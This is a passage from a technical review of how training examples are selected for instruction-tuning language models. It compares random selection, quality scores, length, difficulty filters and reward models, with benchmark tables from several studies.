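where Σ means adding up over the kinds. For the highest scores, M is 70.6%, 19.3% and 10.2%. The first sum is .096 and the second .150, so the divergence is half of .246, or .12. It is zero when the proportions match exactly and reaches its maximum of .69 when the two sets have no kind in common.

The arithmetic is the same whether a formula or an LLM judge produces the scores. A length formula might give refusals low scores because they are short, and a judge might do so because they give the user nothing. The judge could be right that a typical refusal is a duller example than a typical factual question. But after 9,000 factual questions, one more probably teaches the model less than each of its first few hundred refusals would, and scoring examples one at a time can't account for that. A more accurate judge would not fix this, and it could separate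 the kinds of example even more sharply if they really do differ in average quality.

Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, used the same divergence to explain why random selection is hard to beat. Real pools seldom come with labels for every kind of example, so they used the model to turn each example into a vector and clustered the vectors. They used five measures of difficulty, including perplexity, to select between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets, and trained Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on each selection. Random selection always had the lowest divergence and often the highest accuracy. Across methods and sizes, the correlation between divergence and accuracy ranged from −.71 to −.90.

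Part of this correlation may come from size alone. A set with 75% of the data necessarily resembles the pool more than a set with 1%, and it also gives the model more to learn from. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation.

Their second experiment varies coverage directly. They divided the pool into as many clusters as there were examples to keep and took one example at random from each. On the three multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection, as one would expect if a random draw already covers a narrow pool. On 50,000 examples from the much more varied Tülu 3, cluster sampling beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons and tied in one. With a quarter of the data, it scored 40.2 on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 37.5 for random selection and 29.5 to 32.3 for four of the difficulty measures. With 5% of the data, however,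 random selection scored higher on that test, 36.5 to 31.8. Taking the highest-perplexity example from each cluster, instead of a random one, did not improve results.

Xia and colleagues had found a similar pattern. When they selected OpenHermes examples by cross-entropy, Qwen2 scored 55.0 on school math, compared with about 83 after training on random data and 72.4 for the untrained model. Its other scores hardly changed, so the selection had probably lost most of the useful math examples. When they restored coverage by applying cross-entropy within clusters, the math score returned to 81.1. They tried the same change with all four methods that score examples separately, on both models. It recovered much of the loss in the worst selections, but none of the eight results reached the random average, so the scores added nothing beyond the restored coverage.

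IFD's results in the Tülu 2 pool fit the same explanation. IFD selected a large share of its examples from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The model trained on its selections did very well on AlpacaEval but scored 17.0 on SQuAD, while random selection led to a score above 80. LLM judges can cause the same kind of loss. For example, filtering Alpaca by ChatGPT's grades removed a disproportionate share of its programming examples. This may be why a diversity rule improved Pang and colleagues' selections more than correcting the grades did.

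### Clean pools and mismatched tests

A defender of scoring could reply that random selection only looks good when the pool has few problems, or when the tests don't measure what the filter was meant to improve.

Some evidence supports the point about clean pools. A perfect filter can replace only about 200 bad examples in a random 10,000 if 2% of the pool is defective, compared with 3,000 if 30% is. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had already discarded every generated trace with a wrong final answer before they applied their formula, so the largest improvement may have come before the test began. Diddee and Ippolito removed every example that any of their selectors had chosen, then drew random sets from what remained. These sets did worse than all the other selections in most evaluations, which suggests that the selectors had found useful examples, although removing that many examples could also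 have left a lopsided pool.

The largest advantage over random selection comes from a specialized pool. Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, put each candidate into a model's prompt as a demonstration and measured how much it helped the model predict the responses to related instructions. They kept the most helpful candidates but skipped near-duplicates. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the selected 30% of a medical dataset scored 46.0 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 29.5 when trained on a random 30%. The selected data also gave higher scores on two other medical tests and with a second model, by 2.5 to 20 points.

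The random baseline in this experiment looks suspiciously weak. On the medical part of MMLU, Llama scored 71.3 after training on the full dataset and 45.7 after training on a random subset of about a third of it, a much larger drop than the other studies suggest. Han and Huang don't report repeating the random draw, so we can't tell whether the low score was bad luck, and their main experiments have no random baseline. Their selector also includes a diversity rule, so the experiment doesn't show that scores work alone.

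Clean data is an unlikely explanation for other results. Xia and colleagues describe WildChat as noisy, with conversations that jump between unrelated subjects, yet none of the six selectors beat the random average by more than 1.3 points. Even in Yang, Li and colleagues' pool of low-graded examples, selecting by LLM grades beat random selection on only one of the two models.

The point about mismatched tests is stronger. RDS+ won because it used samples of the tests, and it lost badly when the samples represented only one kind of task. Most of the other scores are meant to measure general quality or difficulty, while the benchmarks cover many unrelated skills, so a varied set has an advantage whatever its average quality. A developer who wants a model for a single purpose has less reason to preserve the pool's variety.

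Even for a general assistant, the pool's proportions may be a poor guide. About 71% of the Tülu 2 pool came from one source, OpenOrca, and a plain random draw copies that imbalance. The balanced draw, which also used no measure of quality, scored three points higher. A low Jensen–Shannon divergence means a selection resembles its pool, which is useful only if the pool has roughly the mix the developer wants.

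None of these large-pool experiments tested whether the trained models refuse harmful requests or give dangerous advice. If one example in a thousand teaches something harmful, a random draw of 10,000 will contain about ten of them. A filter that removed all ten might not change any of the benchmark scores in this section.

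## Whether the same score works for mathematics, code and other subjects

Large pools such as OpenHermes and Tülu 2 mix mathematics, code, science and ordinary conversation, and most selectors apply one score to everything. A single score works only if a high value means the same thing in every subject. If longer responses make better training data in mathematics but worse data in code, a selector that favors length improves the mathematics data and worsens the code data. A developer has to train models to detect this problem, as with the reversal in FLAN.

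Two teams have done this on a large scale. They trained models on many published datasets, rather than filtering one pool, and correlated each dataset's average scores with the results.

### Response length in mathematics and code

*OpenDataArena* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on more than 120 public fine-tuning datasets, in over 600 runs, and tested the resulting models on 22 benchmarks. It also scored the datasets in three ways. LLM judges graded qualities such as clarity and correctness, either for the instruction alone or for the instruction and response together. Small specialized models estimated properties such as "thinking probability", which is how likely an instruction is to require multi-step reasoning. The third score was the length of the responses.

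The table gives some of the rank correlations between these scores and the trained models' results. A rank correlation is 1 if datasets with higher scores always produce better models, and −1 if they always produce worse ones.

| Score | Mathematics | Code | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | .81 | −.29 | .40 |
| Thinking probability of the instruction | −.69 | .54 | not given |
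| Clarity of the instruction | −.51 | not given | not given |

Length was the strongest positive predictor, particularly in mathematics and science. Judges' grades for the instruction and response together, such as correctness and completeness, also generally correlated positively with results. Grades for the instruction alone were often weak or negative predictors, and the instruction's complexity had almost no relation to overall performance. The researchers conclude that the response determines most of an example's value. In code, many correlations had the opposite sign from those in other subjects, which the researchers attribute to a preference for concise, efficient solutions.

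The −.51 for clarity probably doesn't mean that confusing questions improve a model's mathematics. Perhaps judges rate dense competition problems as less clear than simple word problems, and the competition problems are better training data.

### Whether code really favors short answers

The negative correlation for code may also have another cause. *Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for individual datasets tested in the same way. The four datasets in this table contain reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem before answering.

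| Training data | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 | Code, Qwen2.5 | Code, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 50.1 | 52.4 |
| MiroMind-M1 (mathematics) | 71.0 | 26.3 | 63.6 |
| AM-Thinking (mathematics) | 77.4 | 39.5 | 59.5 |
| AM-Thinking (code) | 52.3 | 68.7 | 75.8 |
| OpenThoughts3 (mathematics, code and science) | 71.8 | 67.0 | not given |

Both mathematics datasets made Qwen2.5 much worse at code. Reasoning traces about code made it much better, and so did OpenThoughts3, whose responses average more than 14,000 tokens. The correlation of −.29 for code probably includes datasets on all subjects, as the platform's published rankings do. If so, it may arise only because many of the longest datasets are about mathematics. The correlation is also weak. With 50 datasets, for example, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −.53 to −.01.

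The base model also matters, because the same two mathematics datasets improved Qwen3's code results. *OpenDataArena* ranks 23 datasets by how well they train Qwen2.5 and, separately, Qwen3. The two rankings correlate at .90 for mathematics, .35 for science, .28 for code and −.32 for general tasks. A score that perfectly predicted the general-task ranking on Qwen2.5 would therefore correlate negatively with the ranking on Qwen3.

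A developer filtering a code pool needs to know whether long answers about code make better training data than short ones. *Z1* (2025) comes closer to testing this, with models trained on reasoning traces for code problems that were chosen either at random or by length. A random set of 16,000 traces gave the lowest score, 48.5, but it was also the smallest set. Gao and colleagues built a mixed dataset of 101,000 examples, favoring the longest examples within clusters for both code and mathematics. Training on this dataset raised Qwen2.5's code score from 50.1 to 64.4. Neither study compared equal numbers of long and short code answers, but neither gives any reason to prefer short ones.

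### What else differs between datasets

The .81 for mathematics also has other possible explanations. *OpenDataArena* used a learning rate ten times higher when training Qwen2.5 on long reasoning data than on other data, and cut examples off at 32,768 tokens instead of 4,096. These are reasonable choices for long texts, but some of the apparent benefit of length could come from the higher learning rate. Moon and colleagues found that training settings alone can determine which dataset performs best.

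Long responses also tend to come from newer and stronger models. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) kept a set of code questions fixed and changed only the model that answered them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 44.2 on mathematics, code and science tests after training on answers from QwQ-32B, 42.3 with answers from DeepSeek-R1, and 29.0 with answers from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. A correlation between response length and test results across datasets can easily be due to the answering model rather than to length.

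Longer responses are not clearly better among datasets that all contain reasoning traces. Gao and colleagues found that responses in the mathematics part of AM-Thinking were much shorter than those in OpenThoughts3, yet Qwen2.5 averaged 62.8 on nine mathematics tests after training on AM-Thinking and 57.0 after OpenThoughts3. The high correlation may therefore mostly reflect the difference between full reasoning traces and brief answers.

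Tests can favor one style of answer. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared models under different limits on output length. The untuned models improved steeply once the limit let them finish reasoning, while the tuned models stopped early and gained nothing from a higher limit. Fine-tuning therefore seemed helpful under a low limit and harmful under a high one. A low limit would similarly penalize a model that had learned to write long reasoning traces.

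The 120 datasets are not independent observations, because developers build new datasets from old ones. *OpenDataArena* traced the sources of 70 leading datasets and found a network of 411 datasets with 941 links between them. Some contained test questions. One mathematics dataset included the benchmark Omni-MATH, and one code dataset included LiveCodeBench. Models trained on such datasets can score highly on those benchmarks regardless of what the responses in the datasets look like.

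Necula and colleagues explained alignment's odd results in FLAN by removing examples with a high ratio of response length to prompt length. When they instead removed examples with high alignment, the results for the length ratio barely changed. This difference is good evidence that the length ratio mattered more than alignment. A similar check on the mathematics correlation would look only at datasets with responses from the same model.

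### Eighteen scores in six subjects

Liang and colleagues compared 18 scores in six subjects, using 14 candidate datasets for general tasks and 8 to 10 for each other subject. For every subject, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on each dataset with the same training settings, then correlated the datasets' average scores with the models' test results.

The table covers eight of the scores. The first measures how closely a dataset resembles a reference dataset. QuRating's score for required expertise, Deita's quality score and FineWeb-Edu's score for educational value all come from models trained to imitate quality judgments. Superfiltering uses language-model losses, and MTLD measures variety of vocabulary. Each figure is the absolute value of the average correlation across the three base models. "Mixed" means the correlation was positive for some base models and negative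 for others.

| Score | General | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference | .68 | .86 | .72 | .77 | .18 (mixed) | .36 |
| Reward model | .59 | .79 | .42 | .27 | .14 | .28 (mixed) |
| Required expertise | .32 | .69 | .72 | .65 | .23 (mixed) | .24 (mixed) |
| Deita quality | .23 | .47 | .10 (mixed) | .63 | .16 (mixed) | .04 (mixed) |
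| Educational value | .41 | .60 | .37 | .34 | .13 (mixed) | .31 (mixed) |
| Perplexity | .46 | .63 | .45 | .49 | .50 | .31 |
| MTLD | .39 | .62 | .55 | .33 | .34 | .52 |
| Superfiltering | .23 | .21 | .07 (mixed) | .31 | .67 | .48 |

The reward model's score was informative in mathematics (.79) but much less so in medicine (.27) and finance (.14). InstructMining's formula depends heavily on a reward score, so it could also be less informative on a pool of medical data.

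Required expertise was a good predictor in mathematics and science. Its correlation was nearly as strong in medicine, but Liang and colleagues list medicine among its failures, which implies that the correlation there was in the wrong direction. If so, keeping the examples that seemed to need the most expertise would have selected the worse medical data.

In law, the correlations of Deita's quality score for Qwen (.46) and Mistral (.24) had the opposite sign to the one for Llama (.59). The score would therefore have been misleading for at least one of the models, even though the average of .04 suggests it was merely uninformative.

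Perplexity and MTLD were the only scores in the table whose direction was the same for all three base models in every subject. The direction could still differ between subjects, so a developer would have to check it for each one. Computing MTLD and a second vocabulary measure took less than 3 seconds per dataset, compared with 110 for the reward model and 435 for Deita quality. The learned raters were better in particular subjects but were not more dependable across subjects.

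### What eight datasets can establish

With so few datasets, even strong correlations are uncertain. To be statistically significant at the 5% level, a correlation must exceed .71 with 8 datasets, .63 with 10 and .53 with 14. In medicine, the correlation for similarity to a reference is .77, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly .14 to .96. The reward model's is .27, with an interval of about −.54 to .82. The intervals overlap too much to tell which score is better. Using three base models adds less evidence than it seems to, because all three were trained on the same eight datasets.

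The number of comparisons adds to the problem. Eighteen scores, six subjects and three base models make 324 correlations, of which about 16 would reach significance by chance if no score contained any information. For one model and one subject, 18 independent random scores would have a 60% chance of producing at least one significant result. The strong results in mathematics are too consistent to dismiss as chance, but Superfiltering's lead in finance could well be luck.

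*What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) is based on even less evidence. It reports that a score called semantic flow correlated −.80 with results in mathematics and code, and that factuality correlated 1.0 with results in science. It concludes that no single quality profile suits every model and subject. Its table of results by subject consists of round values such as .40, .60 and 1.00, which are typical of rankings of only four datasets. With four datasets, a score has a 1 in 24 chance of ranking them perfectly by luck.

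Like InstructMining, these studies correlate averages over whole datasets, and a pattern between groups may not hold for the examples within a group. They are therefore most useful for choosing between datasets, though a developer filtering a single pool can use them mainly to decide which indicators to test.

### Distance to a reference dataset

The best predictor in the table is Liang and colleagues' own, the Distributional Alignment Score. It compares a candidate dataset with a reference dataset on the same subject. A language model turns 5,000 random examples from each into vectors of 4,096 numbers. The similarity of two vectors x and y is

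κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them and σ is set to 1. Identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and the value falls toward zero as they move apart. The distance D between the datasets then comes from three averages:

D² = average similarity within the candidate + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two.

The score is −D, so it is highest when the candidate closely resembles the reference. Suppose the average similarity is .70 within the candidate, .72 within the reference and .68 between them. D² is then .70 + .72 − 1.36 = .06, and D is about .24. If the similarity between the datasets were only .60, D would rise to about .47. Unlike a judge's grade, this measure accounts for variety, because 5,000 near-copies of one good example would have a very high average similarity to each other, which would make D large.

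For mathematics, the reference was a set of 460,000 problems that Gao and colleagues had built from datasets known to train good models. The candidates were three mathematics datasets and seven general ones. A high correlation is fairly easy to get with this mix, because any measure that separates the two groups will correlate with the results if mathematics data teaches mathematics better. For example, if the three mathematics datasets produced test scores 10 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 3 within each group, a yes-or-no label for "mathematics" would have a correlation of .84 with those test scores. Liang and colleagues did not include such a label among their 18 scores, so it is unclear how much the distance adds to knowing a dataset's subject.

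The measure did poorly in finance and law. In finance, the correlation for Qwen ran in the opposite direction from the other two models'. Liang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the pools, which had one dataset on the subject and seven on other topics, but the medical pool had the same composition and its correlation was .77. Their second explanation, that general-purpose vectors represent the specific conventions of finance and law badly, seems more plausible. Or the reference datasets for these subjects may have resembled the tests less closely.

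Ivison and colleagues' RDS+ also favors data that resembles a target, and it lost its advantage when its samples represented the final tests poorly. The distance carries the same risk. It is also computed for a whole dataset, so it cannot rank the examples in a pool without an additional procedure for building the selected set.

### Choosing questions for reasoning data

Guha and colleagues tested selectors within the same sources, which removes many of the differences between datasets. In a series of more than 1,000 experiments, they first found the best sources of mathematics, code and science questions, then varied the filter. Each filter selected questions, DeepSeek-R1 answered them, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. They compared random selection with several filters:

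| Filter | How it scores a question |
|---|---|
| fastText | A linear classifier separates wanted from unwanted text |
| Embeddings | Distance between vectors that represent the texts |
| Rated difficulty | GPT-4o-mini judges how hard the question is |
| Response length | A language model answers the question, and longer answers count as better |

fastText represents a text as the average of learned vectors for its words and short word sequences, then applies a fitted weight to each number in that average. It is an indicator formula, but the indicators are learned features of the wording that a person would struggle to name. It is very fast, and developers often use it to filter pretraining text.

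The learned rater's difficulty rating worked best for code, and response length worked best for mathematics and science. Both did better than fastText and embeddings in all three subjects. The best filters improved on random selection by 4% in mathematics and 6% in code. The researchers chose the best filter for each subject by its average score on tests in all three subjects. On the code tests alone, another filter scored 28.8 and the difficulty rating scored 27.7, a difference of less than two standard errors.

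In mathematics and science, the number of tokens in a model's answer predicted a question's training value better than a language model's rating of its difficulty. This method takes considerable compute because a model has to answer every question first. The filter usually worked better with answers from stronger models. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that models wrote longer answers as easy questions became harder, but that length didn't reliably track difficulty among hard questions. Length may therefore be better for removing easy questions than for finding the best hard ones.

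The choice of source mattered more than the filter. The best and worst sources of code questions were 17.2 points apart. Drawing code questions from the two best sources gave an average of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for the best 16. This seems to contradict the evidence that varied training sets work better, but the tests covered only mathematics, code and science. Training on so few sources would do more harm to a general assistant.

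### Filtering the answers

Guha and colleagues also filtered the answers. They generated 63,200 and had each filter keep half. The table shows the results for mathematics data.

| Answers kept | Mathematics tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 65.6 | 41.9 |
| Random half | 64.8 | 41.6 |
| Shortest | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| Verified by a GPT model | 61.4 | 40.0 |
| Without long paragraphs | 64.5 | 38.0 |

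No filter beat the random half. Filtering answers with the LLM check led to scores 3.4 points lower on the mathematics tests, a larger gap than test noise alone would normally produce. For code, the best answer filter was fastText, trained to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's answers to programming problems from GPT-4o-mini's. For science, keeping the longest answers worked best. In every subject, training on all the answers worked about as well as using the best filter, so the researchers dropped answer filtering.

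Gao and colleagues found that it helped to filter solutions with a model that compared each one with a known correct answer. Training on 100,000 questions with verified solutions gave an average score of 77.0 on four mathematics tests, compared with 75.0 for unverified solutions. Most of the gain came from the two harder tests. This filter may have helped because checking a solution against a known answer is a much narrower task than judging whether a long solution is good.

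### A three-step filter for 1,000 examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, reduced 59,029 questions with reasoning traces to a training set of 1,000. Most of the work consisted of explicit rules:

1. They removed examples with generation errors or bad formatting, which left 51,581. From these they accepted 384 directly because they trusted the sources.
2. They removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could already answer, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet checking the attempts against reference solutions. This left 24,496.
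3. Claude sorted the questions by field, such as geometry or biology. The researchers then repeatedly picked a field at random and drew a question from it, favoring questions with longer traces, until they had 1,000.

The language model answered narrow questions about correctness and subject, and a fixed procedure made the selection.

They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the result, called s1K, and on several alternatives. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reprints the comparison. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

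| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Evenly spread over fields | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| Longest traces | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

The longest traces did best in science and no better than random ones in mathematics. This fits Guha and colleagues' results for science, but not their finding that length was also the best filter for mathematics questions. Choosing only the longest 1,000 of 59,000 traces is very strict, and length may be only weakly related to difficulty among traces that long. Selecting evenly across fields also did badly on AIME, perhaps because it included fewer mathematics questions to make room for other subjects.

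The large percentage-point gaps on AIME come from differences of four to seven problems. The model trained on s1K solved 15, while the models trained on random, longest and evenly spread data solved 11, 10 and 8. Muennighoff and colleagues calculate that the true difference between the longest set and s1K could be from 0 to 36.7 points. Their intervals account for the choice of test questions, but not for variation between training runs. Training on s1K took 7 GPU hours, compared with 394 for the full pool, so the filter saved much computation even though its exact advantage over a random draw is uncertain.

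The comparison also leaves out the most interesting single rule, which is to choose questions only because the Qwen models had failed them. The researchers instead tested difficulty alone by choosing the longest traces.

### Questions that a smaller model gets wrong

Gao and colleagues ran that missing comparison on a larger pool of mathematics questions. Each selector picked 100,000 questions, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on each selection. The table gives the average over four tests.

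| Selector | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B failed all four attempts | 44.7 |
| Deita complexity score | 39.2 |
| Diversity (sampling from clusters) | 38.4 |
| Random | 37.2 |
| Answer probability | 31.9 |
| Thinking probability | 24.0 |

Actual failures predicted training value better than a model's estimate of complexity. Selecting by thinking probability was far worse than selecting at random. This was consistent with its correlation of −.69 across mathematics datasets, so in this case the pattern between datasets also held for selection within a pool. A developer who knew only the positive correlation in code would have expected thinking probability to do better than random.

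The winning rule beat random selection by 18.3 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 it scored 34.2, slightly below random selection's 35.0. Each test has only 30 problems.

For their final dataset, Gao and colleagues also removed questions that might be impossible or badly worded, by requiring a stronger model to solve each one at least once in five attempts. If the smaller model solves a question with probability p on each attempt and the stronger one with probability q, the question survives both steps with probability

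(1 − p)⁴ × (1 − (1 − q)⁵).

A question with p = .5 and q = .9 has about a 6% chance of being kept, while one with p = .1 and q = .5 has a 64% chance. The two steps reduced 3.3 million questions to 460,000. The rule adapts to the models that attempt the questions, so the same question can be useful for a weak model and too easy for a strong one.

The same score may not transfer to other kinds of data. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) trained models on reasoning problems that combine images and text. It tested two filters separately, one based on how often a model had answered correctly and one that removed very short examples. Both lowered performance. The paper attributes this to a loss of variety in the answers, and it kept all 583,000 examples.

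Counting failures also requires a correct answer to check against. Gao and colleagues discarded proofs for this reason. They also discarded yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the answers. Code can be checked with automated tests. Advice about a chirping smoke alarm or a refusal has no single correct answer, so a developer filtering such examples still has to rely on a judge or on indirect indicators.

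## Preference data: adding up rated attributes or trusting one overall score

When there is no known answer to check against, developers usually have a person or a model compare or rate responses. The rater can give one overall verdict, or can rate attributes such as correctness and clarity separately, and a formula then adds up the ratings. In several of the studies below, both methods start from learned ratings, so comparing them comes closer to Meehl's question about how to combine information than most filtering experiments do.

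### How well people agree

Human agreement limits how well any selector can predict human ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how the chip maker Nvidia had about 1,000 people rate responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

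Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Attribute | First ratings | After clearer guidelines and checks | After removing disputed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | .465 | .706 | .791 |
| Correctness | .472 | .715 | .793 |
| Coherence | .169 | .387 | .428 |
| Complexity | .293 | .416 | .427 |
| Verbosity | .342 | .536 | .548 |

The final figures are high partly because Wang and colleagues filtered out disagreement. They collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most closely. They then removed about 10% of the examples because the helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. In all, they and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations.

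People agreed much more on overall helpfulness than on coherence, so asking a narrower question did not make agreement easier. The comparison slightly understates agreement on coherence, because nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.6 out of 4, and kappa falls when the responses differ little.

If we treat the first kappa for helpfulness as the reliability of one rater, the best possible selector would correlate √.465, or .68, with one rater's scores. Averaging three raters raises the reliability to 3 × .465 / (1 + 2 × .465), or .72, and the highest possible correlation to .85. The summarization raters agreed on 72% of comparisons between two responses, so a reward model that matches one of them 70% of the time does about as well as a second rater would.

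### Fourteen features and a logistic regression

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, built a reward model that is an indicator formula. A prompted language model rates each response from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factuality, relevance and level of detail, and response length is the fourteenth. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict which of two responses people preferred:

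P = 1 / (1 + e^−(λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + … + λ₁₄Δ₁₄)).

Each Δ is the difference between the two responses on one standardized feature, and each λ is that feature's weight. An ordinary reward model uses the same equation, but a neural network's output replaces the weighted sum.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks what Java programming can create. One response explains that Java is for writing applications, and the other is the single word "Robots". GPT-3.5 rates the first response higher by 0.70 on helpfulness, 0.99 on detail, 2.26 on factuality and 2.36 on attention to context, and rates the two equally on readability. The four features that differ have weights of .246, .235, .187 and .043 respectively, so the weighted differences add up to about .93. Before counting the other nine features, the formula gives the first response a 72% chance of being preferred.

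Every rating scale runs from bad to good, so a developer choosing signs in advance would make all 13 weights positive. With GPT-3.5 as the rater, only two of the regression's weights were negative, and both were small. The sizes of the weights were less stable across raters. Helpfulness had a weight of .246 with GPT-3.5's ratings and .037 with those of Flan-T5-XL, a smaller open model, while readability went from .184 to −.120. Most of the features correlate positively, so a plain sum would probably have done almost as well, but Go and colleagues did not test one.

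They compared the formula with an ordinary reward model, fine-tuned from Flan-T5-XL on the same preference data. To test consistency, they built two versions of each kind of model from separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. They used the first version to pick the best of up to 256 responses and the second to score the picks. The scores from the two ordinary reward models diverged further as the number of candidates grew, while those from the two formulas stayed close together. About 500 comparisons were enough to make the formulas consistent. The formulas' scores also stayed closer to those of two established reward models trained on much more data, which suggests that the formulas generalize better.

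Go and colleagues then had each selector pick the best of 16 responses and asked Claude 2 to compare the pick with a response chosen at random from the same 16. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the pick on two datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) and SHP (replies to questions posted online).

| Selector | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with GPT-3.5's ratings | 81.0% | 67.2% |
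| Formula with Flan-T5's ratings | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary reward model, same data | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Established reward model, more data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

The established models, which give one overall score, beat the Flan-T5 formula on both datasets. The formula's advantage over ordinary reward models may therefore hold only when preference data are scarce.

This comparison also changes the type of model, because the formula uses a prompted model and the ordinary reward model is fine-tuned. Another test in the same paper separates that change from the effect of adding up several ratings. When Go and colleagues selected by Flan-T5's helpfulness rating alone, the picks won 70.7% of the time on HH-RLHF. Adding five more features raised this to 75.4%, and using all 14 gave 74.2%. So one overall rating from a prompted model accounts for about 12 of the 15 points between the ordinary reward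 model and the full formula. The remaining 3.5 points are about the size of the standard errors and could easily be noise. If they are real, some of the gain may come from breaking ties, since a single rating from 1 to 10 often leaves several of 16 candidates tied.

### Nvidia's weighted attributes

Wang and colleagues used their human ratings to train a reward model with five outputs, one for each attribute. For the version built on Llama 3 70B, they combined the outputs with these weights:

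score = .65 × helpfulness + .80 × correctness + .45 × coherence + .55 × complexity − .40 × verbosity.

Consider two invented responses to the question about the chirping smoke alarm. Response A says in clear prose to remove the battery and doesn't mention a new one. Response B says to put in a new battery, but it rambles and repeats itself. A rater following Nvidia's guidelines might score them like this:

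| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4.45 |
| Response B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4.20 |

A wins, although B is more helpful and more correct. A also wins, by 7 to 5, if each weight is replaced by 1 or −1 with its sign kept. If the formula includes only the first three attributes, as it did when Wang and colleagues chose training pairs, B wins by 5.25 to 4.70. In this example, the choice of attributes matters more than the exact weights. Under Nvidia's guidelines, raters also give a separate pass-or-fail mark for safety, which isn't part of the sum and could be used to reject response A however well written it was.

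Human ratings of helpfulness and correctness correlate at .94, so weighting both largely means counting the same thing twice. Both ratings also vary nearly twice as much as those for the other three attributes. Shifting weight from one to the other would therefore change few rankings.

Wang and colleagues chose the weights by searching for the best score on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. The model's 88.8% accuracy on that test is therefore slightly inflated, though five weights can't overfit almost 3,000 comparisons by much. A larger version scored 92.0%, the highest at the time, while GPT-4 prompted as a judge scored 85.9%.

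That lead did not carry over to a different test. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) checked reward models against people's choices between similar responses. Nvidia's larger model, which adds up rated attributes, agreed with people 57.5% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, prompted as a judge, agreed 64.8% of the time, and a much smaller reward model from Skywork reached 62.9%.

### Scores that don't compare across prompts

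An ordinary reward model learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than one that scores 2 on another. Yet a filter that ranks a whole pool compares scores across prompts.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this matters. Their main pool had 378 prompts with four responses each, and one person had rated every response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each selector kept the highest-scoring 30% of responses.

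| Selector | Average human rating of the kept responses |
|---|---|
| Random | 2.83 |
| Three reward models trained on preference pairs | 3.20 to 3.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 3.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge | 3.26 |
| Three reward models trained on attribute ratings | 3.28 to 3.33 |
| Perfect knowledge of the ratings | 3.73 |

The reward models had only seven or eight billion parameters, but they did about as well as the Claude judges. All three attribute models did slightly better than all three pairwise models. This doesn't show that adding up attributes helps, because Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used only the helpfulness output of each attribute model. The attribute models more likely did better because they learned from ratings on a fixed scale, where a score means the same thing for every prompt.

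A controlled experiment supports this explanation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models that differed only in whether they learned each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model that didn't learn the averages ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%). But the responses it selected from the whole pool had an average rating 0.12 points lower, so a developer who chose between the two models by their accuracy on pairs would have picked the worse filter.

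Subtracting the average score of some reference answers to the same prompt from a response's score lowered the ratings of the selected responses for all six reward models, by .07 to .33 points, because some prompts do have better responses than others. This correction also lowered the quality of selected news summaries for five of the six models, and of selected responses to IFEval's checkable instructions for all six. In all these tests, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the quality of the selected responses and did not train models on them.

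*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that reward models and LLM judges matched human ratings much less closely when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Selecting the top 1% of a good pool means comparing such responses.

### Meta's combined filter

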